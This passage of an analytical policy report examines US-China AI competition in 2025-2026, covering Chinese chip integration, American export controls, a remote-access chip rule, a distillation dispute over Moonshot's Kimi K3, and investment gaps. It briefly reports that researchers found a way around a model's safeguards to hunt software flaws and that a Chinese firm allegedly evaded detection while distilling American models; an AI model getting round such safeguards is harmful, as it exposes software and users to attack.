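Companies and state bodies are cooperating on the narrower goal of making Chinese chips usable for AI. Nvidia's chips are hard to replace partly because so much software exists for them. In early December 2026 the state-owned China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a model trained entirely on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips with Huawei's software. Engineers from both companies adjusted the model to suit the hardware and raised training speed by 15 to 30 per cent.

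Other companies are doing similar work separately. The delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips in June, and ByteDance completed the main stage of training for a series of open models on Chinese hardware. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its models on Ascend chips. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence maintains FlagOS, shared software that supports 35 chips from 21 makers, so developers don't have to rewrite a model for each chip.

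An analyst quoted in Global Times calls this "system-level integration across the industry chain". The newspaper belongs to the Party and has an interest in presenting the effort as a success. Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that foreigners often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. The small scale of these projects supports some caution. *AI 2027*'s compute forecast rates a 910C at about 0.4 H100e, so China Telecom trained its model on roughly 3,300 H100e. That is about 0.2 per cent of the pooled compute that China has in mid-2026 in the *AI 2027* scenario.

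The cooperation could still make a later merger easier. If FlagOS works as described, Chinese engineers have already solved part of the problem of combining different makes of chip. In *AI 2027*, they solve that problem with the help of a stolen model.

### Diffusion, a race or a merger still to come

One explanation of Beijing's conduct is that it prefers to spread AI through the economy, and AI Plus is the main evidence for this. According to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of a New York Times report, China's leaders want robots and AI services to help with an ageing population and a shortage of rural doctors, and they put such applications ahead of AGI. On this view, China would not concentrate all its resources on one model even if it had the chips.

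Another explanation is that China is racing as fast as its chips allow. When MiniMax released its M4 model in late 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, scored it 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and Semafor reported that ByteDance was developing a rival to Mythos. Companies without enough computing power for the largest training runs may emphasize cheap, widely used models because those are the ones they can build. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the developers' priorities to both industry constraints and government policy.

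Both accounts could be true, one of the government and the other of the companies. The government's discouragement of Nvidia chips fits either account. A government that wanted the best possible model next year would take every chip it could get, but one that expected a long race might accept weaker chips now to avoid depending on its rival.

A third possibility is that Beijing would consolidate after a larger shock. Xi told business leaders and officials in February 2026 that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that policy has swung between growth and control as leaders' view of China's technological and economic position changed, so the present arrangement may not last. In one version of this possibility, the state keeps a Chinese model as capable as Mythos for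 itself. Four ChinaTalk writers put the chance of that at 10, 15, 20 and 45 per cent, a range that shows how little can be concluded from the public evidence.

China may be choosing to focus on spreading AI through its economy, or it may be trying to race the United States without enough chips. The best test is where new chips go once they are less scarce, particularly those in state-funded data centres. If China's largest training runs grew in step with its chip supply, and local governments gave their compute to frontier developers first, the shortage would have been holding back a race. If most of the new compute went to running models for factories, hospitals and government offices, the focus on spreading AI would look like a real preference.

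Data on chip supply would be of little use in testing the third possibility, which depends on a shock. Mythos was a moderate shock, and it led to diplomacy, export rules and a reported rival from ByteDance, but no known merger. Supporters of this view could always reply that the shock was too small, so they need to say in advance what would be large enough, such as an attack on Chinese infrastructure with an American model or an American decision to merge its own laboratories. If competing companies then handed over chips and researchers to a common project, that would support their view. A halt to open releases would be much weaker evidence, because some Chinese developers have already begun to keep their best models closed for commercial reasons.

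## How the American system of government responded to Chinese AI, 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came closer to American models than many Americans had expected. After each release, the U.S. government encouraged private firms to build faster instead of pooling them. After Kimi K3, it also tried harder to keep American chips and model outputs from Chinese developers.

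### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that reasons in steps before answering. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day as investors began to fear that good AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Trump said R1 was a wake-up call for American industry.

Much of the American response had begun before share prices fell. On 21 January the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. Two days later, Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days. R1 made these existing programmes easier to justify, much as Japan's Fifth Generation project had helped DARPA.

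The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It proposed faster permits for data centres, packages of American chips and models for allies to buy, and stricter enforcement of export controls, including ways to check where advanced chips are. Private companies would continue to develop frontier models.

The administration was less consistent about denying China chips than the plan suggests. In April 2025 it had barred Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence, but it reversed that decision in July. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Nvidia had argued that cutting off China would push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips, and the two governments were also negotiating over trade.

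### Who can act

Private companies own nearly all the compute in the United States, so a president who wanted a single national project would need their cooperation, a great deal of money or emergency powers. The Defense Production Act, which the president uses to merge the laboratories in *AI 2027*, allows the government to put its own orders ahead of a company's other orders. Using it to take over most of an industry would almost certainly be challenged in court.

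The president can act more freely against foreigners. After declaring an emergency, he can freeze a foreign company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. The Commerce Department can require licences for exports and put a foreign company on its Entity List, which cuts the company off from most American technology. These measures don't need a vote in Congress, so the executive can start restricting a rival much faster than it can start a programme of its own.

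In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI, defined as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to give AI the highest priority in defence supply. This would have paid private firms to go faster without requiring them to merge.

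Two years later Congress had not created a national AGI project. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump began by executive order in November 2025. It uses the Energy Department's laboratories to apply AI to science, but its goal is not AGI. Other agencies have since joined, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology signed an agreement in August 2026 to work on the mission. AI companies were already spending heavily without a national project. The White House's 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by attributing the American lead in AI to the industry's talent and to the refusal to burden it with regulation.

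### Checks on American models

That order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, nevertheless gave the government a part in releasing frontier models. The administration had become worried about hacking after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Developers can volunteer to give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Officials decide which models qualify by using a classified test of hacking ability. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the shorter period as a compromise between the administration's security officials and its opponents of regulation.

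Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, and on Mythos 5, the more powerful model underlying it. It did so because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. The company objected that weaker models, including one of Moonshot's, could find the same flaws.

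The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his agency had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the system is officially voluntary (Gokkoyun, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

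Critics quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) thought the shutdown had given Chinese developers valuable time. It lasted 19 days, about a tenth of a six-month lead. But Anthropic could continue its research while its customers waited, and Chinese developers also lost access to a model they might have learned from. The shutdown probably hurt Anthropic's sales more than it reduced the American lead.

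The government finished its testing framework by early August and kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies do not have to disclose whether they took part, although OpenAI said it had submitted its Astra model. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but wants the government to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as it does for chips. Without published thresholds, she argues, the process depends on companies' relationships with officials.

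According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), the White House has excluded models with publicly available weights from the tests. Anyone can download and alter these models, and many of the best are Chinese, so a delay for a few American companies does little to reduce the risk from open models.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In mid-July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which almost matched the leading American models. American technology shares fell, as they had after R1. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building K3 with help from Fable. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports his claim that Moonshot had an internal platform for distilling American models that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had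 acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

Given the dates, Fable is unlikely to be the source of most of K3's ability. Anthropic launched Fable a few days before the shutdown of 12 June and restored it on 1 July, about two weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3. A developer could use another model's answers in the last stages of training, which might take only two weeks or so, but it would have had to build most of the model earlier. *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some industry experts made a similar objection. Moonshot could also have learned from older American models. Anthropic had previously accused it of using fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Kratsios did not publish his evidence, Moonshot did not respond, and the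 Chinese government rejected the accusations.

The two accusations about chips also differ legally. Bringing GB300 servers into China would break American export controls. Using servers in Thailand was much less clearly illegal, because the controls covered the sale of chips and American officials had advised that renting out computing power was not an export.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions the day before Kratsios spoke, and he also raised the possibility of an Entity List designation. But Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July, and sanctions could not recall them after that. The technology editor quoted in Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* argued that a government can't stop software at the border and would do better to strengthen its own defences.

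The administration also had reason to be cautious, because Trump was expecting Xi Jinping in September. At their Washington summit, the two presidents agreed to hold a dialogue about the "risks and benefits" of AI. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (October 2026) lists similar distillation accusations against about half a dozen Chinese companies but mentions no penalty on Moonshot.

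### The remote-access rule

Congress had been trying to deal with rented chips since before K3 appeared. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had still not passed it in October. The administration then acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule uses "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean AI, because Trump has ordered officials to use that term, so its "SI semiconductors" are ordinary AI chips.

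The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows it will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. It also covers data centres that bought their chips legally and later take on such customers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will consider each application separately, so the administration can still approve some, as it approved the H200.

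The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the compute China Telecom used to train its modest Xing4.1-Preview.

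Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of 50 unconnected data centres with no other Chinese customers, 35,000 chips in all, without reaching the threshold at any of them. It could use the chips to answer customers' questions but not to train one large model, because connecting the sites would take it over the threshold. The rule therefore restricts training more effectively than inference.

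It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos people see online. This spares a large and mostly harmless business, but the same chips can be used to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. So data centre operators will have to know what their customers are doing as well as who owns those customers.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. American-owned companies are exempt if the sellers file reports. Another provision makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced processors made abroad. The rule also formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

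The administration disagreed internally about issuing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from another law firm, WilmerHale, takes this as a sign of the split. WilmerHale also doubts that existing law clearly allows the rule, since the bureau had earlier supported the bill in Congress, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Acting without Congress was faster, but it exposed the rule to challenge in court and means a later president could withdraw it without a vote.

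K3 was not the only reason for the rule. The Vanguard USA reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned days before K3's release amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy with links to one of the company's customers. Members of Congress were also pressing for stricter controls. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praising the rule as an important step.

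Chinese companies expect American restrictions on computing power to hurt them. According to an analysis in the Hindustan Times, Tencent's president has admitted that the company will train its models more slowly, and the head of Alibaba has said that its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Both companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and income from other businesses. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are in a weaker position because they are unprofitable and need new models to attract investors. Middlemen may still find them computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

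### Anthropic's forecast for denial

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published six months before the rule, argues that closing the loopholes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with "at least several months" at the time of writing.

One argument for tighter controls is that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but too few chips, and that they stay close to the frontier by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. On this view, the laboratories would fall behind if Washington closed these routes. The gap would then widen on its own, because better training methods come from experiments, which also need compute, and the leading models will increasingly help to build their successors.

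In Anthropic's first scenario for 2028, the United States has tightened its export controls, and China cannot match a major new American model until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has left the controls unchanged or loosened them. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, China uses them more widely in its economy and armed forces, and Chinese companies sell cheap AI to much of the world.

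Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first scenario. It sells access to the models that Chinese companies are accused of copying, and it competes with cheaper Chinese models. It asks for a law against distillation attacks and for government help in selling American AI abroad, both of which would protect its revenue. It also does not explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months.

A rough calculation makes the lower part of that range plausible. The Hindustan Times analysis cites estimates that remote access and smuggling provide nearly half of China's compute. If China lost all of it, about 55 per cent would remain. China's official total grew by 146 per cent in the year to September 2026, and at that rate the country would need about eight months to recover the loss. Adding the present lag of about six months gives a lag of 14 months. A 24-month lag would also require Chinese growth to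 slow, or distillation to matter a great deal. The calculation assumes perfect enforcement, which no export control has achieved.

### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic is wrong about how quickly AI will change national power. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and the date has now moved to 2028. Even when a powerful model exists, armies and companies have to reorganise to use it. Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that this took decades, and that electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

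Ding's more recent example comes from OpenAI, where three engineers tried to build a product without writing any code by hand and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. He asks how long a whole economy or army would need to make such adjustments. He also doubts that China would adjust faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at only half the American rate.

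If AI takes ten years or more to shift the balance of power, the case for denying China chips weakens, because the controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry. The more China succeeds, the less American restrictions will matter. Ding adds that tighter controls could damage cooperation on safety, especially if governments later wanted to use the chips to verify an agreement.

Anthropic had already answered part of this by noting that China began its huge investment in chips before the export controls, so Beijing would want its own industry in any case. It also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. According to the Hindustan Times, the bank UBS expects Chinese firms to supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. Both forecasts can be right,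 because a country that can't import chips will use mostly its own, however few it has.

One of Ding's readers complained that he dismisses the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself, which deserves more than the sentence or two he gives it. By October 2026, The Straits Times was reporting that AI systems had begun to improve themselves with little human help. Hacking may also be an exception to slow diffusion. Anthropic reports that Firefox's makers used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, which did not require reorganising the economy. An army's logistics will probably change much more slowly.

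The dispute is therefore largely about timing. If the next two or three years are decisive, the controls can take effect before China replaces the missing chips. If AI's main effects come in the late 2030s, Washington may be using up its influence over Chinese chip supply too early. A first test will come after the February deadline for data centres. If enforcement has been strict and leading Chinese models are still about six months behind at the end of 2027, Anthropic's claim that loopholes kept them close will look much weaker.

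### When would Washington intervene?

Export controls slow a rival but leave open what to do if it succeeds anyway. CNAS, a think tank, wants American officials to rehearse at what point, and by what means, they would step in against a Chinese AGI effort. CNAS divides the contest into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to developing it, one has it, and both have it. Because AGI's arrival may be hard to observe, an American president might not know which phase the contest was in.

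RAND's Two Moonshots exercise avoids that difficulty by telling players at the start that China has a programme and a deadline. CNAS, however, finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. To find out how much evidence officials would need before acting, organisers could give several groups the same crisis and change only the strength of the evidence. If nearly every group waited for proof that would come too late, the government would learn that its plans to intervene were unrealistic.

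The dispute over the remote-access rule also suggests who should take part. Security officials alone might quickly agree on new restrictions, but the real decision would also involve the Commerce Department and companies that expected to lose sales.

### How large a lead is enough?

Amodei wants an American lead partly so that the United States can slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes, he argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them.

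The table shows how many months China would take to catch up if both countries now progress at the same speed, and China continues at that speed while the United States slows down.

| American lead | US 25% slower | US 50% slower | US stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 14 months | 56 | 28 | 14 |
| 24 months | 96 | 48 | 24 |

A 14-month lead would let the United States develop AI at half speed for more than two years. The lead might last longer, since Kokotajlo expects Chinese developers to slow down too when they have less to copy. But the table doesn't show how much time a government needs, because nobody knows how long the safety work will take.

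Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large an American lead over China would be enough and got no clear answer. She thinks the answer depends more on how threatened Americans feel than on any measurement. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people still describe China as catching up or about to win, and new worries replace the ones that fade.

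Some of these worries have little to do with frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't make up for missing chips. A few famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian argues that if every Chinese strength counts as a reason to go faster, "get ahead first" can be used against regulation forever.

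The American record partly supports her. Officials in Washington grew more alarmed between the releases of R1 and Kimi K3, although Chinese developers were still some months behind. But a six-month lead may also matter more than it used to. A country that gets a model like Mythos half a year before its rival can spend those months searching the rival's software for flaws, and earlier models were much worse at this. Officials could be right to want a longer lead than they wanted in 2025, even if the measured gap had not changed.

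Qian's criticism about the target is harder to answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", and in Anthropic's favoured scenario it is still growing in 2028. Neither specifies how large a lead the United States needs before it should begin to slow down. Amodei nevertheless promised in the autumn of 2026 to slow Anthropic's most advanced work, and OpenAI and other American companies made similar pledges. Trump rejected Amodei's call for new rules, and CBS News attributes the White House's support for faster development to the belief that the United States must outpace China.

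## How investment patterns shape a government's response

The White House can urge American companies to build faster, but the companies pay for the data centres and decide how many to build. Chinese companies also pay for many of China's data centres, although the state has more ways to influence how they spend their money. The source of funding affects how a government can respond to a rival's build-up and how easily the rival misreads that response.

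### When companies pay

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy), a Carnegie Endowment paper from June 2026, projected that America's biggest technology companies would spend some $670 billion on AI computing that year, about 2 per cent of US GDP. By the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). These totals are capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, and include some spending unrelated to AI. Higher spending also doesn't always buy more compute. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to more expensive memory chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*.

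AI compute has become concentrated through companies' investment decisions, with no official setting the totals. A company with a large cloud business can afford another data centre, which attracts more AI developers as customers, and their payments help fund the next one. This expansion slows if customers stop paying or investors stop lending. Google alone now holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

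A government that wants this money to go elsewhere can use purchases, subsidies or compulsion. American purchases have been small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American public contracts and grants for AI came to about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, an amount the four companies now spend in about ten days. Washington also took 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and planned to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking, according to OMFIF's *Sovereign funds are becoming the new venture capitalists* (2025). These investments influence who makes chips more than who trains frontier models.

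Subsidies have to be very large to change where companies build. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, losing the usual state tax breaks costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $338 million over its life, while opening a year late costs about $550 million. Faster permits are therefore a cheap way to help, but they help every builder and do not direct chips to a project the government has chosen. To do that, the government would have to compel companies, which would create legal problems.

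### When the state steers

China directs investment mainly through government guidance funds, which steer public and private money into industries the state chooses. A government agency usually manages each fund and can veto its investments. The money comes from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and state banks.

State investment funds can start quickly. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, two Chinese ministries set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. State money can also replace private money. In 2024, Chinese venture capital fundraising fell to its lowest level in almost a decade, and state-owned investors supplied 82 per cent of the new money.

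Spending the money well is harder. The national venture fund that China launched later in 2025 invests through three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds usually run by private investors. Each layer adds its own conditions. Local officials, who change posts every three to five years, want results before they leave and often require companies to reinvest locally. A fund with a nominal horizon of 15 to 20 years can demand returns within five. Local governments also copy one another. Developers proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and have since scrapped more than 100. Many of the finished ones stand idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity.

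Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) give the best-known estimate of the funds' size in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. They traced investments through up to four layers of ownership and found that government funds had put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $19 million each, which is far too little to train a frontier model.

The total is based on a search of companies' registered business descriptions for terms such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation", so it probably includes many firms that have little to do with large models. Most of the money dates from the last ten years of the period, which would make it roughly $18 billion a year. An older estimate by CSET was a few billion dollars a year at most. The two estimates cover different periods and use different definitions, and neither shows how much went to frontier developers.

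Spreading public money widely has some advantages. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds reached poorer provinces that private investors neglected. The funds also backed AI firms with weaker records, which then increased their software output by a larger percentage than privately backed firms did. Fast growth is easier from a low base, but the result is still evidence that the funds were not pure waste. Spreading money this way suits a diffusion strategy better than a race to build one very large model.

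The Chinese state can also steer investment it does not fund. ByteDance raised its 2026 capital budget by at least 25 per cent and gave a larger share of it to domestic chips, partly to heed Beijing's wishes, as Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*.

### How large is the gap?

The United States spends between four and 23 times as much on AI as China, depending on what the estimate includes. Stanford HAI counts private financing of AI companies, such as venture capital, but not guidance funds or the data centres that Google builds with its own revenue. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* (September 2026) counts AI infrastructure. 世界新聞網's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*, a Chinese-language news report, gives Rhodium's figure for the United States. The broadest estimate, from a team affiliated with the think tank China Finance 40 Forum,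 adds the cost of training and running models, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026).

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| AI infrastructure, 2026 | About $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 |
| All AI-related spending, 2026 | $840 billion | $220 billion | 4 |

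Adding the rows would count some money twice, because an investor may give a developer money to rent compute, and the cloud company may use that rent to build a data centre.

The first row is also going out of date. Four Chinese start-ups, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, raised about 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, up from 9 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to 世界新聞網. China's leading developers now depend heavily on investors, as American ones do.

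### Is $200 billion a lot?

The twelve-month Chinese programme in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise costs $200 billion. That is only 30 per cent of the $670 billion that the largest American companies planned to spend in 2026, but 44 per cent more than Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure that year.

The American total of $670 billion pays for many competing projects, and much of the compute serves customers. If the largest American developer can use a fifth of that total, or $134 billion, and spends half of its share on research and training, its AGI effort amounts to $67 billion a year, a third of the Chinese programme's spending.

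Higher compute costs reduce China's advantage. Goldman Sachs estimated in July 2026 that a unit of compute costs two to four times as much with Chinese chips as with imported ones, according to *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. If the programme could buy only domestic chips, its $200 billion would buy what $50 billion to $100 billion buys in the United States. Goldman also finds that Chinese data centres cost much less to build, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, and this would offset some of the difference. On these assumptions, the programme would be about as large as the leading American developer's research effort.

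Construction time is a further problem for the programme. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical American data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, and OpenAI needed 13 months for the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas. Even if China built twice as fast as the American average, most of a twelve-month programme would have to run in existing data centres. Intelligence officers would therefore learn more from whether existing chips changed hands than from the size of the budget.

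An announced budget may also overstate the money available. By 2022, Chinese government guidance funds had a combined target of $1.86 trillion but had raised only about $940 billion, according to CSET. The same caution applies to American announcements, since Stargate's $500 billion was the top of a range that began at $100 billion.

### Mistaking spending for a plan

Beijing could easily mistake the American build-out for a national programme. The president announced Stargate at the White House, the government owns part of Intel, and the spending is huge. Even Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who study how companies choose data centre sites, describe nearly $1 trillion of spending worldwide as having the "single goal" of building transformative AI, although many of the data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers. A Chinese analyst could make the same simplification and conclude that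 Washington was directing the effort.

American officials could make a similar mistake about China by adding up the targets of every guidance fund and province. The total would include money that nobody had raised and data centres that nobody used. Officials might then prepare for a centralised project when China actually had many local projects competing for the same chips.

One way to tell commercial investment from strategic state investment is to watch what happens when investors lose confidence. Companies that depend on the market should eventually cut their spending, whereas a government with a strategic goal can continue at a loss. The test takes time, because a rich company can also spend at a loss for a while.

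### The autumn fall in AI shares

Investors began to lose confidence in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together lost about $900 billion in market value at the end of October after reporting their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from a combined $36.4 billion at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times.

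These companies can no longer pay for the build-out from their own income. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta $95 billion. Falling share prices make this more expensive. After a 13 per cent fall like Alphabet's, a company has to issue about 15 per cent more shares to raise the same amount.

Forecasts of the race often assume, as *AI 2027* does, that American compute will keep growing steadily. Suppose a forecaster expects American compute to double in 2027, but a funding shock halves the additions. Compute would then grow by only 50 per cent, which the forecaster expected after about seven months, so the United States would end the year about five months behind the forecast. A delay in compute does not necessarily delay models by the same amount, but the American lead is only around six months, so an error of this size could change a forecast of who is ahead.

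The shock had not yet reduced spending plans by mid-November. All the companies indicated in early guidance that they would spend more in 2027, and Nvidia still forecast $130 billion in sales for its next quarter, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, a German stock-market report. Demand was also strong, and Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. Investors mainly worried that the companies were spending too much to earn a good return.

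China would gain on the United States only if its own build-up continued, and its companies are under similar pressure. Tencent spent more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its free cash flow fell to minus 69 billion yuan, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. MiniMax and Zhipu shares had dropped to about a tenth of their highs. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term compute target because rules on compute are changing around the world, according to 饶 (2026) in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models," according to Stan (2026) in *China’s AI financing gap*.

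Analysts disagree about how far funding limits China's AI development. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks financing will probably matter more than chips in the long run, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Chinese AI developers' revenue covers less than 8 per cent of the year's infrastructure spending. Wang argues that funding is not the main constraint and that Chinese companies need customers abroad more urgently.

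Wang is more convincing about start-ups that make applications or robots, which state funds can support cheaply. Wright is more convincing about frontier models, which need far more money. American export controls also make the financial problem worse, because a Chinese company that must buy domestic chips pays more for the same compute. The controls could therefore work partly by exhausting Chinese companies' budgets, unless the state pays the difference.

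### Would a crash lead to a takeover?

A funding shock would give a government a reason and an opportunity to intervene. Companies' shares would be cheaper, and their managers, who would normally resist state control, might ask for help. A company running out of money would have less power to refuse the government's conditions. Officials might also fear that a rival with steadier funding would catch up.

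But a government can rescue a company without merging it with its competitors. The US government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009 and sold its last shares in 2013, and General Motors remained a separate carmaker throughout. The cost would also discourage a full takeover. Replacing half of the $670 billion would cost about 1 per cent of GDP, or 16 times what American public bodies spent on AI contracts and grants in the twelve years to 2024.

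A government's response to an investment shock would depend heavily on its cause. If investors left because models had stopped improving, officials would have less reason to fear a rival's AGI, and voters would probably object to a rescue. If models kept improving while credit became scarce, the case for public money would be much stronger. The autumn fall looked more like the second kind, since demand was rising and technical progress was rapid. After such a shock, loans, government contracts or minority stakes seem more likely than a single national project.

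In China, state investors would probably step in sooner, as they did when private venture capital shrank. But provinces and cities would have good reason to rescue their own companies, so a crash could increase the state's share of investment without reducing the number of projects.

In the United States, a crash in AI investment could concentrate compute without any government decision. Struggling developers would sell chips or lose researchers to richer companies, and the largest project would grow even if total spending fell. A rival that saw this happen shortly after a government rescue could reasonably suspect a planned merger. To avoid that suspicion, the US government would need to publish the terms of its support, including whether companies had to share their chips or research.

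## What a fair comparison of national AI strategies must include

Estimates of the American lead over China in compute, models and researchers depend on what the analyst counts, as do estimates of spending. A government that relies on the wrong estimate may panic about a distant rival or overlook a close one.

### The same unit and the same date

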